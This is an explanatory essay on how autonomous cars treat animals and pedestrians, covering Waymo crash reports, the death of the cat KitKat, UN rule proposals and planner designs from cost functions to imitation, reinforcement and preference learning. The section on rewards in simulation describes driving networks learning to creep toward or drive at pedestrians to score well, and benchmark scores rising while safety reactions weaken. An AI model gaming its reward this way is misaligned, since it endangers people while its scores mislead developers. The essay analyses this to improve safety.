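Carmakers have mostly treated animals as hazards to the people in the car, so a moose matters a great deal and a cat hardly matters. Volvo's Large Animal Detection System, for example, uses radar and machine learning to respond to animals according to their size, distance and movement. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025) includes this system in a study based on 45 papers, 50 online sources (39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions) and interviews with eight experts.

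The law has traditionally treated animals as property. As passed, the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires British drivers to stop after injuring a dog, horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig or goat, but not a cat. American crash records have a similar gap. In November 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco injured a dog so badly that it had to be put down, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), a copy of Waymo's filing with the federal regulator, lists the crash's severity as "Property Damage. No Injured Reported".

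Others start from the animal itself, such as Oliver Bendel, whom Tran and colleagues quote describing the animals that meet autonomous machines as sensitive creatures capable of suffering. People who agree that animals matter may disagree about why. One of the eight experts said that "a species is not sentient in itself, only the individuals are", while another asked whether the last few hundred members of a species might matter more than one of several billion humans. In Australia, people cull wild horses to protect native frogs, which makes much more sense if rarity counts than if only the individual's suffering does.

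These views often lead to the same behaviour. If a passenger's time is worth £15 an hour, waiting 30 seconds for a cat to move costs 12.5 pence. If driving off has a one in ten chance of killing the cat, waiting is worthwhile as long as the cat is worth more than £1.25 to somebody. Its owner and someone who cares about its suffering would both want the car to wait. The views lead to different behaviour when the animal is wild and has no owner, when it is an insect, and when sparing it puts a person at risk.

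### People first, but by how much

The best-known rule for that last case comes from Germany, where an ethics commission set up by the transport ministry produced a code for automated driving in 2017. Under the code, as Tran and colleagues summarise it, developers must program vehicles to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The code also acknowledges that the constitution protects "higher animals". Several papers in Tran and colleagues' review found that the public and regulators often accept sacrificing animals in unavoidable collisions.

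This settles the case where a car must hit either a dog or a person, but that case is rare. Far more often, the car must choose between hitting the dog and taking a small risk of injuring someone. In Phoenix in December 2025, a Waymo slowed and began moving into the next lane to yield to a dog, and collided with a car that had been travelling behind it. Waymo's report, on Platform Aeronaut, gives the outcome as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

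Braking hard is a risk when another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for a dog, with a human driver following one second behind. If that driver takes 1.5 s to react and then also brakes at 7 m/s², they hit the stopped car at about 35 km/h. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the follower never gets closer than 8 m, but the first car needs 36 m to stop instead of 18 m. With more than 1.5 s between the cars, the follower can stop in time even if the first car brakes hard. An automated car measures that gap continuously, so it can brake for a dog as hard as the traffic behind allows. For a child it should brake fully regardless, because being run over at 50 km/h is much worse than being in a car hit from behind at 35 km/h.

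Swerving to avoid an animal is usually worse than braking. In May 2026 a Waymo travelling at a reported 48 mph (77 km/h) hit a deer that ran in front of it in Burlingame, California, according to Platform Aeronaut. If the car weighed 2,200 kg and the deer 70 kg, the impact would have slowed the car by about 2.4 km/h. A head-on crash with a similar car travelling at the same speed would have stopped it. A deer can still injure people if it comes through the windscreen, and a moose is much more likely to, because most of its weight is above the bonnet. So the car should first slow down as much as it can, and leave its lane only if it has checked that the next one is empty.

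Read strictly, the German rule could forbid even sensible braking for an animal. Suppose hard braking with nobody close behind still has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring someone, perhaps a passenger without a seatbelt. A fleet that braked this way for 1,000 dogs a year would injure one person a century. If avoiding human injury outranks everything else, however small the risk, the cars should run the dogs over. Few people would want that. The remedy is to treat injury risks below a stated level as equal, as planners with ranked rules already do with tiny differences in clearance, and let the rule about animals decide. Somebody then has to publish and defend that level. One of the experts in the study imagined a button that would let users turn animal avoidance on or off, so that they could accept more animal deaths in return for faster trips. The button would at least make the choice visible,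 but the idea is a strong argument for letting a regulator choose instead.

### What the car should do for each animal

The table gives one possible specification.

| Animal | Braking | Swerving | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Early, then as hard as the traffic behind allows | Within the lane, or into one known to be empty | Until it has gone, and any others following it |
| Loose dog | Gently as soon as it is in view, harder if it enters the road | As for a deer | Until it is off the road |
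| Dog on a lead | As for the person holding the lead | Pass wide enough for the full length of the lead | Until both are clear |
| Guide dog with its handler | Early and smoothly, as for a pedestrian with priority | Do not steer round them on a crossing | At a complete stop until both are off the road |
| Cat beneath a stopped car | Already stopped | Does not help | Until the car has seen it leave |
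| Insect | None | None | None |

A lead needs its own rule because a detector may report the person and the dog as separate objects with a gap between them, even though the lead crosses that gap. Also, if the owner stands 1 m from the kerb with a 2 m lead, the dog can get 1 m into the road without the owner moving.

No practical speed guarantees that a car can avoid a loose dog. Under the formula used for children, a dog 5 m from the car's path that can run at 8 m/s would limit the car to 8 km/h. The car should slow early, although this will sometimes fail. It should also allow for someone chasing the dog.

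Insects are different because the planner can do little to avoid killing them. A car with a frontal area of 2.5 m² sweeps through 2,500 m³ of air per kilometre at any speed. Driving slower lets more insects drift around the car, but the main way to kill fewer is to drive less.

### Guide dogs

Blind pedestrians may rely on a guide dog to cross the road, so confusing the dog puts a person at risk. Tran and colleagues report that, according to handlers, guide dogs struggle to judge the speed and direction of electric cars because the cars are nearly silent. Most robotaxis are electric. Guide dogs and delivery robots also get into "stalemates" on the pavement, in which neither gives way. One expert recalled a guide dog barking at a human driver who had stopped short at a crossing.

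The handler also can't see a light or screen showing that the car is stopping. The rolling start that some Waymos make when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road is a poor idea here, since the handler may not hear it and the dog may stop or turn back. The car should brake early, stop where drivers normally stop, and stay still. If the software can't tell a guide dog from a pet, it can do this for anyone at a crossing with a dog beside them, which would add a few seconds to the trip.

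Guide dogs also ride in the cars. Waymo accepts trained service animals but not emotional support animals, according to one Reddit post in the study. Another rider praised the policy but said their dog had seemed uneasy without a visible driver. Experts suggested that trainers might have to teach dogs to recognise an automated car as one they should board.

### KitKat

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo stopped on 16th Street in San Francisco's Mission District to pick up passengers. KitKat, a tabby who lived at a shop called Randa's Market, walked off the pavement and sat partly under the car's front right corner. Meg Brigman, who had stroked him earlier, crouched down and tried to coax him out, but he retreated further under the car. She stepped back, and the car drove off. Its rear right tyre hit him at 5 mph, according to Waymo's report on Platform Aeronaut, and he died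 soon afterwards at an emergency vet's.

Three days later Waymo said that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, published the statement along with the company's promise to donate to an animal charity. In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released security footage, and Mission Local reported that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds. Waymo had also told the federal regulator in November that the cat was sitting under the corner of the car and a pedestrian was reaching for him. According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), Waymo spokeswoman Katherine Barna said the company hadn't mentioned the pedestrian because it did not want to suggest she was to blame. That may be why the statement left Brigman out, but it hardly explains why Waymo said the cat had "darted" under the car.

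A competent and careful human driver who saw Brigman kneel and peer under the front of the car would at least have lowered the window. Several readers who commented on Mission Local's article thought an ordinary taxi driver would have run over the cat too. They may be right that he was invisible from the driver's seat, but Brigman was visible. By Barna's account, the car pulled away once Brigman had moved out of its path. It treated her as an obstacle to wait for and ignored what she was doing.

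### The missing requirement

Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath, as Barna confirmed, and Zeidan and Brigman both wanted the company to add some. It could have prevented this death without them. The cars are designed to have no blind spots around their sides, so they can record an animal going under and notice if it comes out. If nothing has come out, the animal is still there. The rule has the same form as the one for school buses:

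G( animal goes under the car → (stay stopped W animal seen leaving) )

Researchers have built planners that keep track of where a hidden road user could be, and such a planner can treat the space under the car as one more hiding place. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Mission Local that automated cars lack "object permanence" and do not keep track of anything that drops out of sight, which is too strong as a general claim.

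A cat may fall asleep under the car, or the cameras may miss it leaving, so after half a minute the car should ask a remote worker to look at the images or a passenger to look underneath. The rule doesn't help if the cat crept under while the car was parked with its sensors off. For that, the car needs a sensor underneath. If the car hits an animal, it should stop and tell somebody. After the November dog collision, a passenger wrote in a post quoted by Mission Local that the passengers were left trying to reach customer support while a crowd gathered.

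The car could also have responded to Brigman. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, told The New York Times that reading her crouch as a sign of trouble "sounds like a hard problem" for an automated system. It is hard in general, but a simpler rule would have worked here. If anyone crouched or knelt beside a stationary car, the car would wait ten seconds after they moved away and then check with a human. The same rule would protect a child reaching for a ball. Many of the people who triggered it would only be tying a shoelace, but the delays would be small. If it happened at one pickup in 200, then 500,000 rides a week would lead to 2,500 waits, or about seven hours of passengers' time, worth roughly £100.

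Bystanders had no quick way to stop the car. The official method was to scan a QR code on the outside, which leads to a web page with contact details. Brigman thought of hitting a camera or screaming, and afterwards wondered whether she should have stood in front of the car. A specification should not rely on bystanders doing that.

### Dogs, and cats from behind parked cars

A Waymo had already killed a dog in San Francisco in May 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). CarExpert reported that the system detected the dog but the safety driver on board did not see it. Tran and colleagues report that neither braked, and that a Waymo spokesperson said the dog's path made it hard to avoid. That may be true, but a system that has identified a dog can at least start braking, and even late braking reduces the impact speed.

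The 2025 collision is harder to assess. Waymo reported that the car was travelling at 20 mph when its front right side hit the dog, and did not mention any slowing. In June 2026 another dog came out between two parked cars in San Francisco, and the car slowed and moved left but still hit it, according to Platform Aeronaut. In a Los Angeles report from the month before, the car also slowed for an animal that ran from the kerb (Platform Aeronaut gives the speed as 28 mph). The 2025 report may omit braking because there wasn't any, or only because its writer was brief.

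Many of these animals came from behind other vehicles. In Austin in September 2025, a Waymo was driving at 26 mph (42 km/h) down a narrow street with vehicles parked on both sides when a cat came out from behind one of them, according to Platform Aeronaut. In a second Austin report from that month, an animal emerged in front of a parked vehicle (Platform Aeronaut). In Tempe, Arizona, an animal crossed through a gap in a queue of stopped traffic (Platform Aeronaut).

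These reports can also help a safety assessor judge the risk to children. At 42 km/h, a car with the reaction time and braking used earlier needs 13 m to stop, so it could not have stopped for a small child who ran out from the same place 10 m ahead. The Austin collision happened at 11:34 p.m., when a child was unlikely to be there, and a planner that uses likelihoods might reasonably drive faster at that hour. But an animal collision on such a street at four in the afternoon would be a warning about children. Slowing down for people who might be hidden would also protect cats, without any further slowing.

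### Detecting and predicting animals

Tran and colleagues studied how automated vehicles respond to animals by watching videos, 15 of which showed cars, mostly Teslas and Waymos. Successful detections were more common than failures. Teslas slowed, rerouted or braked for deer, bears and smaller animals, and Waymos seemed to detect dogs reliably, with or without their owners. In two videos, however, Teslas hit deer that were standing still at night. One Tesla's screen showed a deer variously as a small bird, a large cat and a pedestrian.

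This is weak evidence about rates, because people post videos of whatever surprises them. A wrong picture on the screen also doesn't necessarily mean the planner was wrong, since a car can brake correctly for something it has misclassified. But misclassification affects prediction. If a deer is classified as a pedestrian, the planner will predict that it moves at walking pace.

Controlled studies are scarce. Only nine of the 45 papers had directly studied animals' encounters with autonomous machines, and the examples given involve drones, delivery robots, guide dogs and robotic lawnmowers. The lawnmower study found that many of the mowers failed to detect hedgehogs and injured them badly, especially young ones.

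Kangaroos are the best-known difficulty, because they move in unpredictable bursts. A hop can also mislead a camera about distance. Many camera systems judge how far away something is from where it touches the road. If the camera is at height H and a kangaroo at distance D has its feet at height z, the line of sight through its feet reaches the road at

D × H / (H − z)

If a system using a camera 1.4 m above the road estimates distance by assuming an animal's feet are on the ground, a kangaroo 30 m away will appear to be 47 m away when it hops half a metre into the air. The estimate drops back to 30 m when the kangaroo lands, so software that calculates speed from these estimates will get absurd answers. Radar and lidar avoid the problem by measuring distance directly.

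The right model depends on the species. Cassowaries, which are large flightless birds, tend to follow set paths, so a map of where they cross would help more than a sophisticated model for predicting their movements. One expert's team chose ordinary and thermal cameras to detect them, then learned that cassowaries aren't active at night. A developer entering a new region should therefore consult a local ecologist before choosing sensors, and several of the experts in the study recommended such collaboration from the start.

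### "Pet destroyers"

Avoiding animals became a selling point for robotaxis in October 2026. Tesla extended the hours of its robotaxis in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., and when asked why they couldn't run later, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). In an interview soon afterwards, Musk called Waymos "pet destroyers" and said that Tesla had solved the problem and would release an update, but gave no date or data, according to a Daily Mail article reprinted as Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026).

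According to federal figures in the same article, Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals, six of them domestic, between July 2025 and July 2026. Tesla reported one, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so it probably covered more than 100 million miles in that time. Tesla's fleet was much smaller. Even with its mileage, a single crash would be too few to estimate a crash rate precisely, because the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.03 to 5.6.

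The counts are also incomplete. Companies had to report any contact until June 2025, but since then they have had to report only crashes above a certain severity, according to IIHS. The newer count therefore can't be compared with the older total of at least 14 Waymo animal collisions since 2021, which the Los Angeles Times gave in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Hits a Dog In San Francisco, Reigniting Safety Debate*. There is also no good figure for human drivers, who kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), and rarely report it.

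The two companies also have different problems. Grey fur on grey tarmac is hard for Tesla's cameras to pick out, but Waymo's lidar supplies its own light and measures shape. SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* reports that Waymo's newest sensor set has a lidar redesigned to pick out small objects near larger ones, but doesn't present this as a response to the animal deaths. The redesign might help with a cat beside a parked van, but it wouldn't have saved KitKat, because the car lost track of him after he went underneath.

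If Musk's explanation is right, Tesla restricted its operational design domain to shorter hours partly for the sake of pets, which is more than any regulator had asked for. But OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) points out that Musk's post left unclear whether the 11 p.m. limit depended on that work.

### Animals in the UN rules

In May 2026, Sentient Futures, a nonprofit concerned with how technology affects animals, asked the UN working party responsible for Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant, since an annex lists their behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some called the definition critical and asked whether including animals would require an ADS to respond to insects. They postponed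 the matter to a July meeting in Brussels, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, so the UN adopted the rules in June without the change.

The objection about insects is a fair point about drafting but a weak reason to leave animals out. A regulation can limit a duty to animals above a certain size, or to those a car can detect and respond to. Such a limit would cover a cat and exclude a moth without requiring anyone to decide whether moths can suffer.

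Proposals to change the accompanying guidance followed. One would interpret "other road user" to cover both people who use the road knowing its rules and "other sentient entities", such as children and animals, that can't be expected to respond predictably to signals or rules. Manufacturers would address both groups in their safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal groups children with animals because both are hard to predict, which doesn't imply that they matter equally. But the word "sentient" again leaves it unclear whether insects are covered, because scientists still disagree about whether they are sentient.

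Another proposal would add animals to the examples used for driving situations and test scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs). The third, which would list children near the roadway as safety-relevant objects, also covers animals, including those "under the vehicle carriage" (GlobalAutoRegs). That wording would require a manufacturer to explain in its safety case what its car does about a cat like KitKat. The word "objects" is less suitable. Tran and colleagues criticise a standard for care robots that treats animals and bystanders as "safety-related objects", no different from a fixed obstacle. A car that treated a cat this way would predict that it would stay where it was.

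GlobalAutoRegs lists all three as proposals and records no decision on them. If the working group accepts them, they will change only the guidance, which helps manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. Changing the definition would take an amendment to the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has asked for authority to draft amendments, with first drafts expected by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. In the meantime, an assessor who wants to know what a car does about animals can rely on the annex, which already lists how animals behave.

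## Building the behaviour: planners, learning from drivers and learned judgement

A duty to wait for a cat or slow down for a ball has no effect until it reaches the planner. Developers can write such duties as penalties that the planner tries to minimise, have a network learn them from recorded driving, train them with rewards, or check the planner's choice against rules before the car acts on it. One car can combine all four methods, and each fails around people in different ways.

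### Adding up costs

The weighted sum used to choose between three ways past a cyclist is a cost function. Most such functions combine penalties for risk, discomfort and lost time. Suppose a man is walking towards a spot where people often cross, and the planner has two candidate paths. The figures are invented.

| | Yield | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds lost | 6 | 0 |
| Braking, in m/s² | 2 | 0 |
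| Chance of hitting the man, per million | 1 | 20 |

Suppose each second lost adds 1 to a plan's cost, each m/s² of braking adds 1, and each one-in-a-million chance of hitting him adds 0.5. Yielding costs 6 + 2 + 0.5 = 8.5 and driving on costs 10, so the car yields. An engineer then raises the weight on lost time from 1 to 1.5, perhaps because passengers complain that the car is too slow on empty roads. Yielding now costs 11.5, so the car drives on in front of the man, even though the weight on risk has not changed.

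The weights also imply a price for hitting somebody. In the original version, a collision that is certain to happen counts the same as 500,000 lost seconds, or 139 hours. At £15 an hour, that is about £2,080. To match the £250,000 used in earlier examples, the weight on risk would have to be 60 instead of 0.5. The car would then yield whenever driving on added more than about one chance in 7.5 million of hitting him. No predictor is likely to be that accurate, so errors in the risk estimate would often decide whether the car stopped.

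### Whose risk counts

A cost function can also leave out everyone except the passengers. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that counts the risk to every road user. For each candidate path and each person, the planner multiplies the chance of a collision by the expected harm, scored from 0 to 1. It estimates harm mainly from the speeds and masses involved, using a separate curve for people who are not inside a vehicle.

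The planner then applies a cap, the maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above the cap only if every other path is also above it or worse, so it stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too risky. Among the paths that pass, it adds up lost time, discomfort and a risk cost built from four principles:

- total risk, averaged over everybody involved;
- equality, measured by the differences in risk between people;
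- the worst-off, measured by the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- responsibility, which discounts the risk to people who cause the danger themselves.

If no path passes, only the risk cost counts.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran this planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Vulnerable road users faced clearly lower risks than with the selfish planner, while the people in the car faced slightly higher ones. Harm from the simulated collisions did not show the same improvement for vulnerable road users, which the researchers attributed to the small number of collisions and to errors in the risk model. They weighted all the principles equally as an example, and left society to choose the real weights and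 the cap.

Giving equal weight to average risk and to the difference in risk between people can lead a planner to choose a path that endangers one person more and helps nobody. Suppose that on one path the passenger's risk is 1 in a million and a pedestrian's is 5 in a million, and on another they are 4 and 5 in a million. The average risk is 3 on the first path and 4.5 on the second, while the difference between the two people is 4 on the first and 1 on the second. Adding the average and the difference gives 7 for the first path and 5.5 for the second, so the planner takes the second because its sum is lower. With two people, the weight on equality has to be less than half the weight on average risk to prevent this.

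The responsibility discount is harder to defend. It is partly meant to discourage people from stepping into the road because they know the car will stop. That works only if they know the car gives less weight to their safety when they do, and a maker is unlikely to advertise this. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the discount would also apply to someone who ran into the road to escape an attacker. It would apply to a child who ran after a ball, too. The harm estimate deliberately ignores age, so a developer who wants extra care for children has to build it into the predicted chance of a collision.

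*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) warns that a car that minimises risk from its own viewpoint may raise it from someone else's. The car may calculate that it can stop in 8 m, but a pedestrian doesn't know that. The paper's proposed planner can switch between viewpoints, and it drives more cautiously when others would find its next move hard to predict.

### Copying human drivers

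Instead of writing cost functions, a developer can train a network to drive as people do, which is called imitation learning. The network receives recorded camera images and the car's speed, and outputs a path for the next few seconds. The training program measures how far each point on that path is from where the human driver went, adjusts the network to shrink the gap, and repeats this over a very large number of recordings. Tesla's end-to-end network learns this way. *Article 39*, a web page supporting Tesla's application for European approval, describes the network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans".

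The weakness of learning from drivers is that many people do not drive well around pedestrians. In the American figures on crossings without signals, only 25% of drivers yielded where the limit was 35 mph. A network that always chose the most common response there would never yield, and one that reproduced the mixture would yield a quarter of the time. A network that averaged yielding and not yielding would slow a little and roll through the crossing, which no driver did. Developers often avoid averaging by having the network propose several paths and score them, but the network still learns the scores from what drivers did.

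The network can also learn the wrong reason to stop. Only 3% of drivers in those figures yielded when the oncoming vehicle had not, so other cars' behaviour would seem an excellent guide to when to stop. Waymo told the Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler that its car might decide not to stop if adjacent cars don't yield, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. The safety argument for this is that a car that stops alone can draw a pedestrian into the path of the car in the next lane. But Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, and the argument would let every car wait for another to stop first. Outsiders can't tell whether engineers wrote this behaviour or a network learned it. A good driver instead treats another car's stopping as a warning. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022),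 a review, notes that when a neighbouring car slows and stops, people infer that a pedestrian they can't see may be crossing.

Makers build some human driving habits into their cars on purpose. In October 2020 Tesla gave a group of test users software that could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) under certain conditions. It decided on a recall in January 2022, after two meetings with the federal regulator, according to a recall report in the AI Incident Database. In its European application, Tesla asks to let the car exceed the speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic. As evidence, it reports that in a sample of cases above the limit, the car almost never drove faster than the fastest vehicle nearby. This shows that the car fits in with traffic, but a car doing 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone still needs about 7 m more to stop for a pedestrian than one driving at the limit,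 regardless of the speed of other vehicles.

### Where the recordings run out

Choosing drivers carefully would remove some bad habits, but it wouldn't supply rare events. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that most recorded driving is straight ahead, where keeping the current speed is nearly always right. On one popular dataset, simple networks that received only the car's own motion came about as close to the human path as sophisticated networks that used images.

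In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested what this does in an emergency. They took recordings of real driving at 5 to 40 km/h and drew a pedestrian or a stationary car into the camera images at a point the car would reach within two seconds. Everything else in the images stayed the same, so any change in the planned path was due to the inserted object. Even at 40 km/h, a car two seconds from an obstacle is 22 m away and needs only about 12 m to stop.

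Six recent models reacted weakly to pedestrians inserted into camera footage. When the pedestrian stood two seconds ahead, seeing them raised the share of safe plans by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points in four of the models. The other two, both from NVIDIA, did better. One of them, Alpamayo 1.5, gained 36 points on footage like its training data, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. When a pedestrian was crossing, 35% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than 5 cm on average. The inserted figures weren't fully photorealistic, but a standard object detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

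A network that imitates drivers can also learn to brake for the wrong object. If drivers in the recordings often slowed near a certain kind of building, the network may learn to slow for the building. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks for this without retraining. It deletes one detected object at a time, measures how much the planned path changes, and compares that with whether the object could physically affect the car. In a planner called SparseDrive, relevant objects had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones on average, but in individual scenes an irrelevant object could shift the path as much as a relevant one. Removing the irrelevant objects with the most influence changed the usual accuracy scores by less than 0.1 m, so those scores would not have revealed the fault.

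Their test of relevance is too narrow for social driving because it counts only objects that are in the car's way or on course to be. It would exclude a crossing guard on the pavement or a woman standing at the kerb with her phone, so the method could classify reasonable caution around them as a mistake and suppress it.

### Rewards in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a network tries many actions, usually in simulation. A program scores each result, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The network can learn to score higher than human drivers rather than only copy them. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) used reinforcement learning alongside imitation to train a network that scored 10.8 points higher than the human drivers on a set of scenes where they had driven badly.

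What the network learns then depends on how the developer scores it. Suppose the developer deducts one point per second of delay and five for each full stop, because passengers dislike stopping. A woman needs five seconds to clear the crossing. A car that stops for her loses ten points, while one that creeps towards her at walking pace loses about five, so the network learns to creep. If the simulated pedestrians also jump back whenever a car gets close, a car that drives at them loses perhaps one point, and the network learns to do that instead. A penalty for collisions wouldn't help, because none happen in the simulation.

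Theodoridis and colleagues measured a subtler version of the problem. Two of their models had versions saved after each stage of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on a common benchmark score that combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. The score does not measure whether the car gives way to somebody waiting. The table shows one model, ReCogDrive, at speeds below 20 km/h, with the object two seconds ahead.

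| Training stage | Benchmark score | Gain in safe plans, standing pedestrian | Gain in safe plans, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on driving | 84.1 | 5.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Imitation | 86.5 | 1.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.6 points | 3.3 points |

The score rose at each stage while the reactions got weaker. Part of the weakening after the first stage may come from a change in the component that produces the path. The other model showed the same pattern between imitation and reinforcement learning.

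Adding emergencies to the simulation isn't enough, because reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour the network already tries. When the researchers had ReCogDrive generate 32 attempts for each of 300 dangerous scenes, the attempts would have reinforced a safe path in only 1.3% of the scenes. So they wrote a safe path for each edited scene themselves, keeping the recorded route but changing the speeds so that the car stopped a metre short of the object, braking at up to 8 m/s². They mixed in equal numbers of ordinary scenes and scenes with the object harmlessly off to the side, so that the network wouldn't learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in.

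Three passes through this data raised the gain in safe plans from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the benchmark score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The training data contained no animals, yet the gain for animals standing in the road rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In real, unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%. That is still a poor result for a driverless car, but the improvement suggests that the network could already recognise the danger and had never learned to brake for it.

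The same approach can teach caution before a person appears. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) builds training scenes in pairs. Both scenes have a vehicle parked at the kerb, but a pedestrian emerges from behind it in only one. In both, the car has slowed to 4 m/s (14 km/h) by the time a pedestrian could emerge. Somebody chose that speed, so the training data contains an assumption about hidden people, and an assessor may not think to look for it there.

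Making a driving model safer can also reduce its progress. In *RefineDrive* (2026), changing how the model learned from its own failures raised three safety measures by 0.5 to 1.2 points but lowered the progress score from 89.0 to 87.2. A single combined score can hide this trade-off, so a developer should report safety and progress separately.

### Regard for other people

A planner that counts only its own delay will push in wherever it is safe to do so. Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how much weight somebody gives to other people's outcomes. It is an angle φ in the formula

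value = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × other person's outcome

At 0° a person cares only about themselves, at 45° they weigh their own and the other person's interests equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person. A negative angle describes someone who gains from the other person's loss.

In the crossing game, the pedestrian loses four seconds if the car goes first, and the car loses five if it gives way. The car should give way if 4 × sin φ is greater than 5 × cos φ, which happens when the angle φ is above 51°. Even a driver who weighed both people equally (φ = 45°) would go first, because that wastes less time in total. If two pedestrians are waiting, the threshold falls to 32°.

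The calculation also works in reverse, from a driver's behaviour to the angle. A driver who gives up five seconds to save one pedestrian four probably has an angle above 51°, and one who won't give up two seconds to save her four is probably below 27°. According to *RACE-SM* (2024), Wilko Schwarting and colleagues combined the angle with game theory in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019) to control a car and estimate what human drivers intended. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) notes from earlier work that adding the angle to a game-theoretic model can make predictions of human drivers' paths significantly more accurate. One observation proves little, though, because a driver who didn't give way may not have seen the pedestrian. A car also has only a few seconds to observe most other drivers.

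Predicting how much regard other people have for others is a different task from choosing how much the car should show. *RACE-SM* cites work by Crosato and colleagues that used the angle with reinforcement learning to vary how a car treats pedestrians. If a developer set that angle by measuring ordinary drivers, the car would behave as selfishly as they do. At a marked crossing the law decides who goes first, so the angle should make no difference there.

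A courtesy term is narrower because it penalizes the car only for the delay or discomfort it causes, compared with what the other person would have experienced without the car. If the car makes a woman wait four seconds, the penalty covers those four seconds but not the time she spends waiting for a bus. The term covers fright only if somebody can measure it, for instance from how suddenly people change pace when the car approaches.

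### Ratings and takeovers

Developers can also ask people which driving they prefer. Preference learning trains a program to give each path a score so that, in a common version, the chance of somebody preferring path A to path B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores two points more than B, that chance is 88%. The planner then learns to produce high-scoring paths, so how it drives depends heavily on what the raters judge. *DriveDPO* (2025) observes that an earlier system tuned its driving to human style preferences without explicitly considering safety, and trains its own model to favour safer paths.

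Whenever the driver of a supervised car takes over, this produces a judgement of the car's driving without extra work. *TakeAD* (2025) treats the expert's action after taking over as preferred and the model's own plan as rejected. But ordinary drivers often take over late, or when nothing was wrong. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian one second late at 30 km/h travels 8.3 m further before braking, and a network that copies the recording learns to brake late too.

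Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to correct for this with 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. They generated versions of each human correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, added variations on the car's own plans, and trained a scorer to choose among them. The scorer learned to give lower scores to whatever had led to a takeover. It replaced the recorded path in about a third of the moments just before a takeover and kept it elsewhere.

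The original model succeeded in 70.9% of 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real drives, a model that only copied the takeovers in 75.3%, and the new model in 81.6%. In one scene with a pedestrian entering the road, the original model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the new model braked earlier and harder and stopped. The other road users in these scenes followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the results can't show how a pedestrian would respond to the earlier braking.

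Takeovers also record only what bothers the person in the driver's seat. Over two thirds of the takeovers that Ren and colleagues collected concerned navigation or lane changes. A driver who is content to pass 60 cm from a pedestrian won't take over, and the pedestrian has no way to record an objection. To capture the pedestrian's view, a maker would have to show raters the same encounter filmed from the kerb.

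### Models that reason in words

Some recent models write an explanation before they choose a path. Developers hope that a model trained on a vast range of text and images can work out what to do in scenes missing from its driving data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version. A vision component turns images from several cameras into a form that a language model can process. The language model writes a short chain of reasoning linking what is visible to a driving decision, for example that the car should slow down because somebody is about to cross. A second component then uses that text, the images and the car's recent motion to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA trained the system on explained examples of driving, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded paths for matching the explanation. In simulation, the system had 25% fewer close encounters than a version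 that only produced paths.

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that the model has to finish its written reasoning before it produces a path, so a longer explanation means a later response. NVIDIA measured a total delay of 99 milliseconds on the road, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m. With a delay of half a second, it would cover 7 m. A car whose model needs longer to reason should keep a faster planner running in the meantime.

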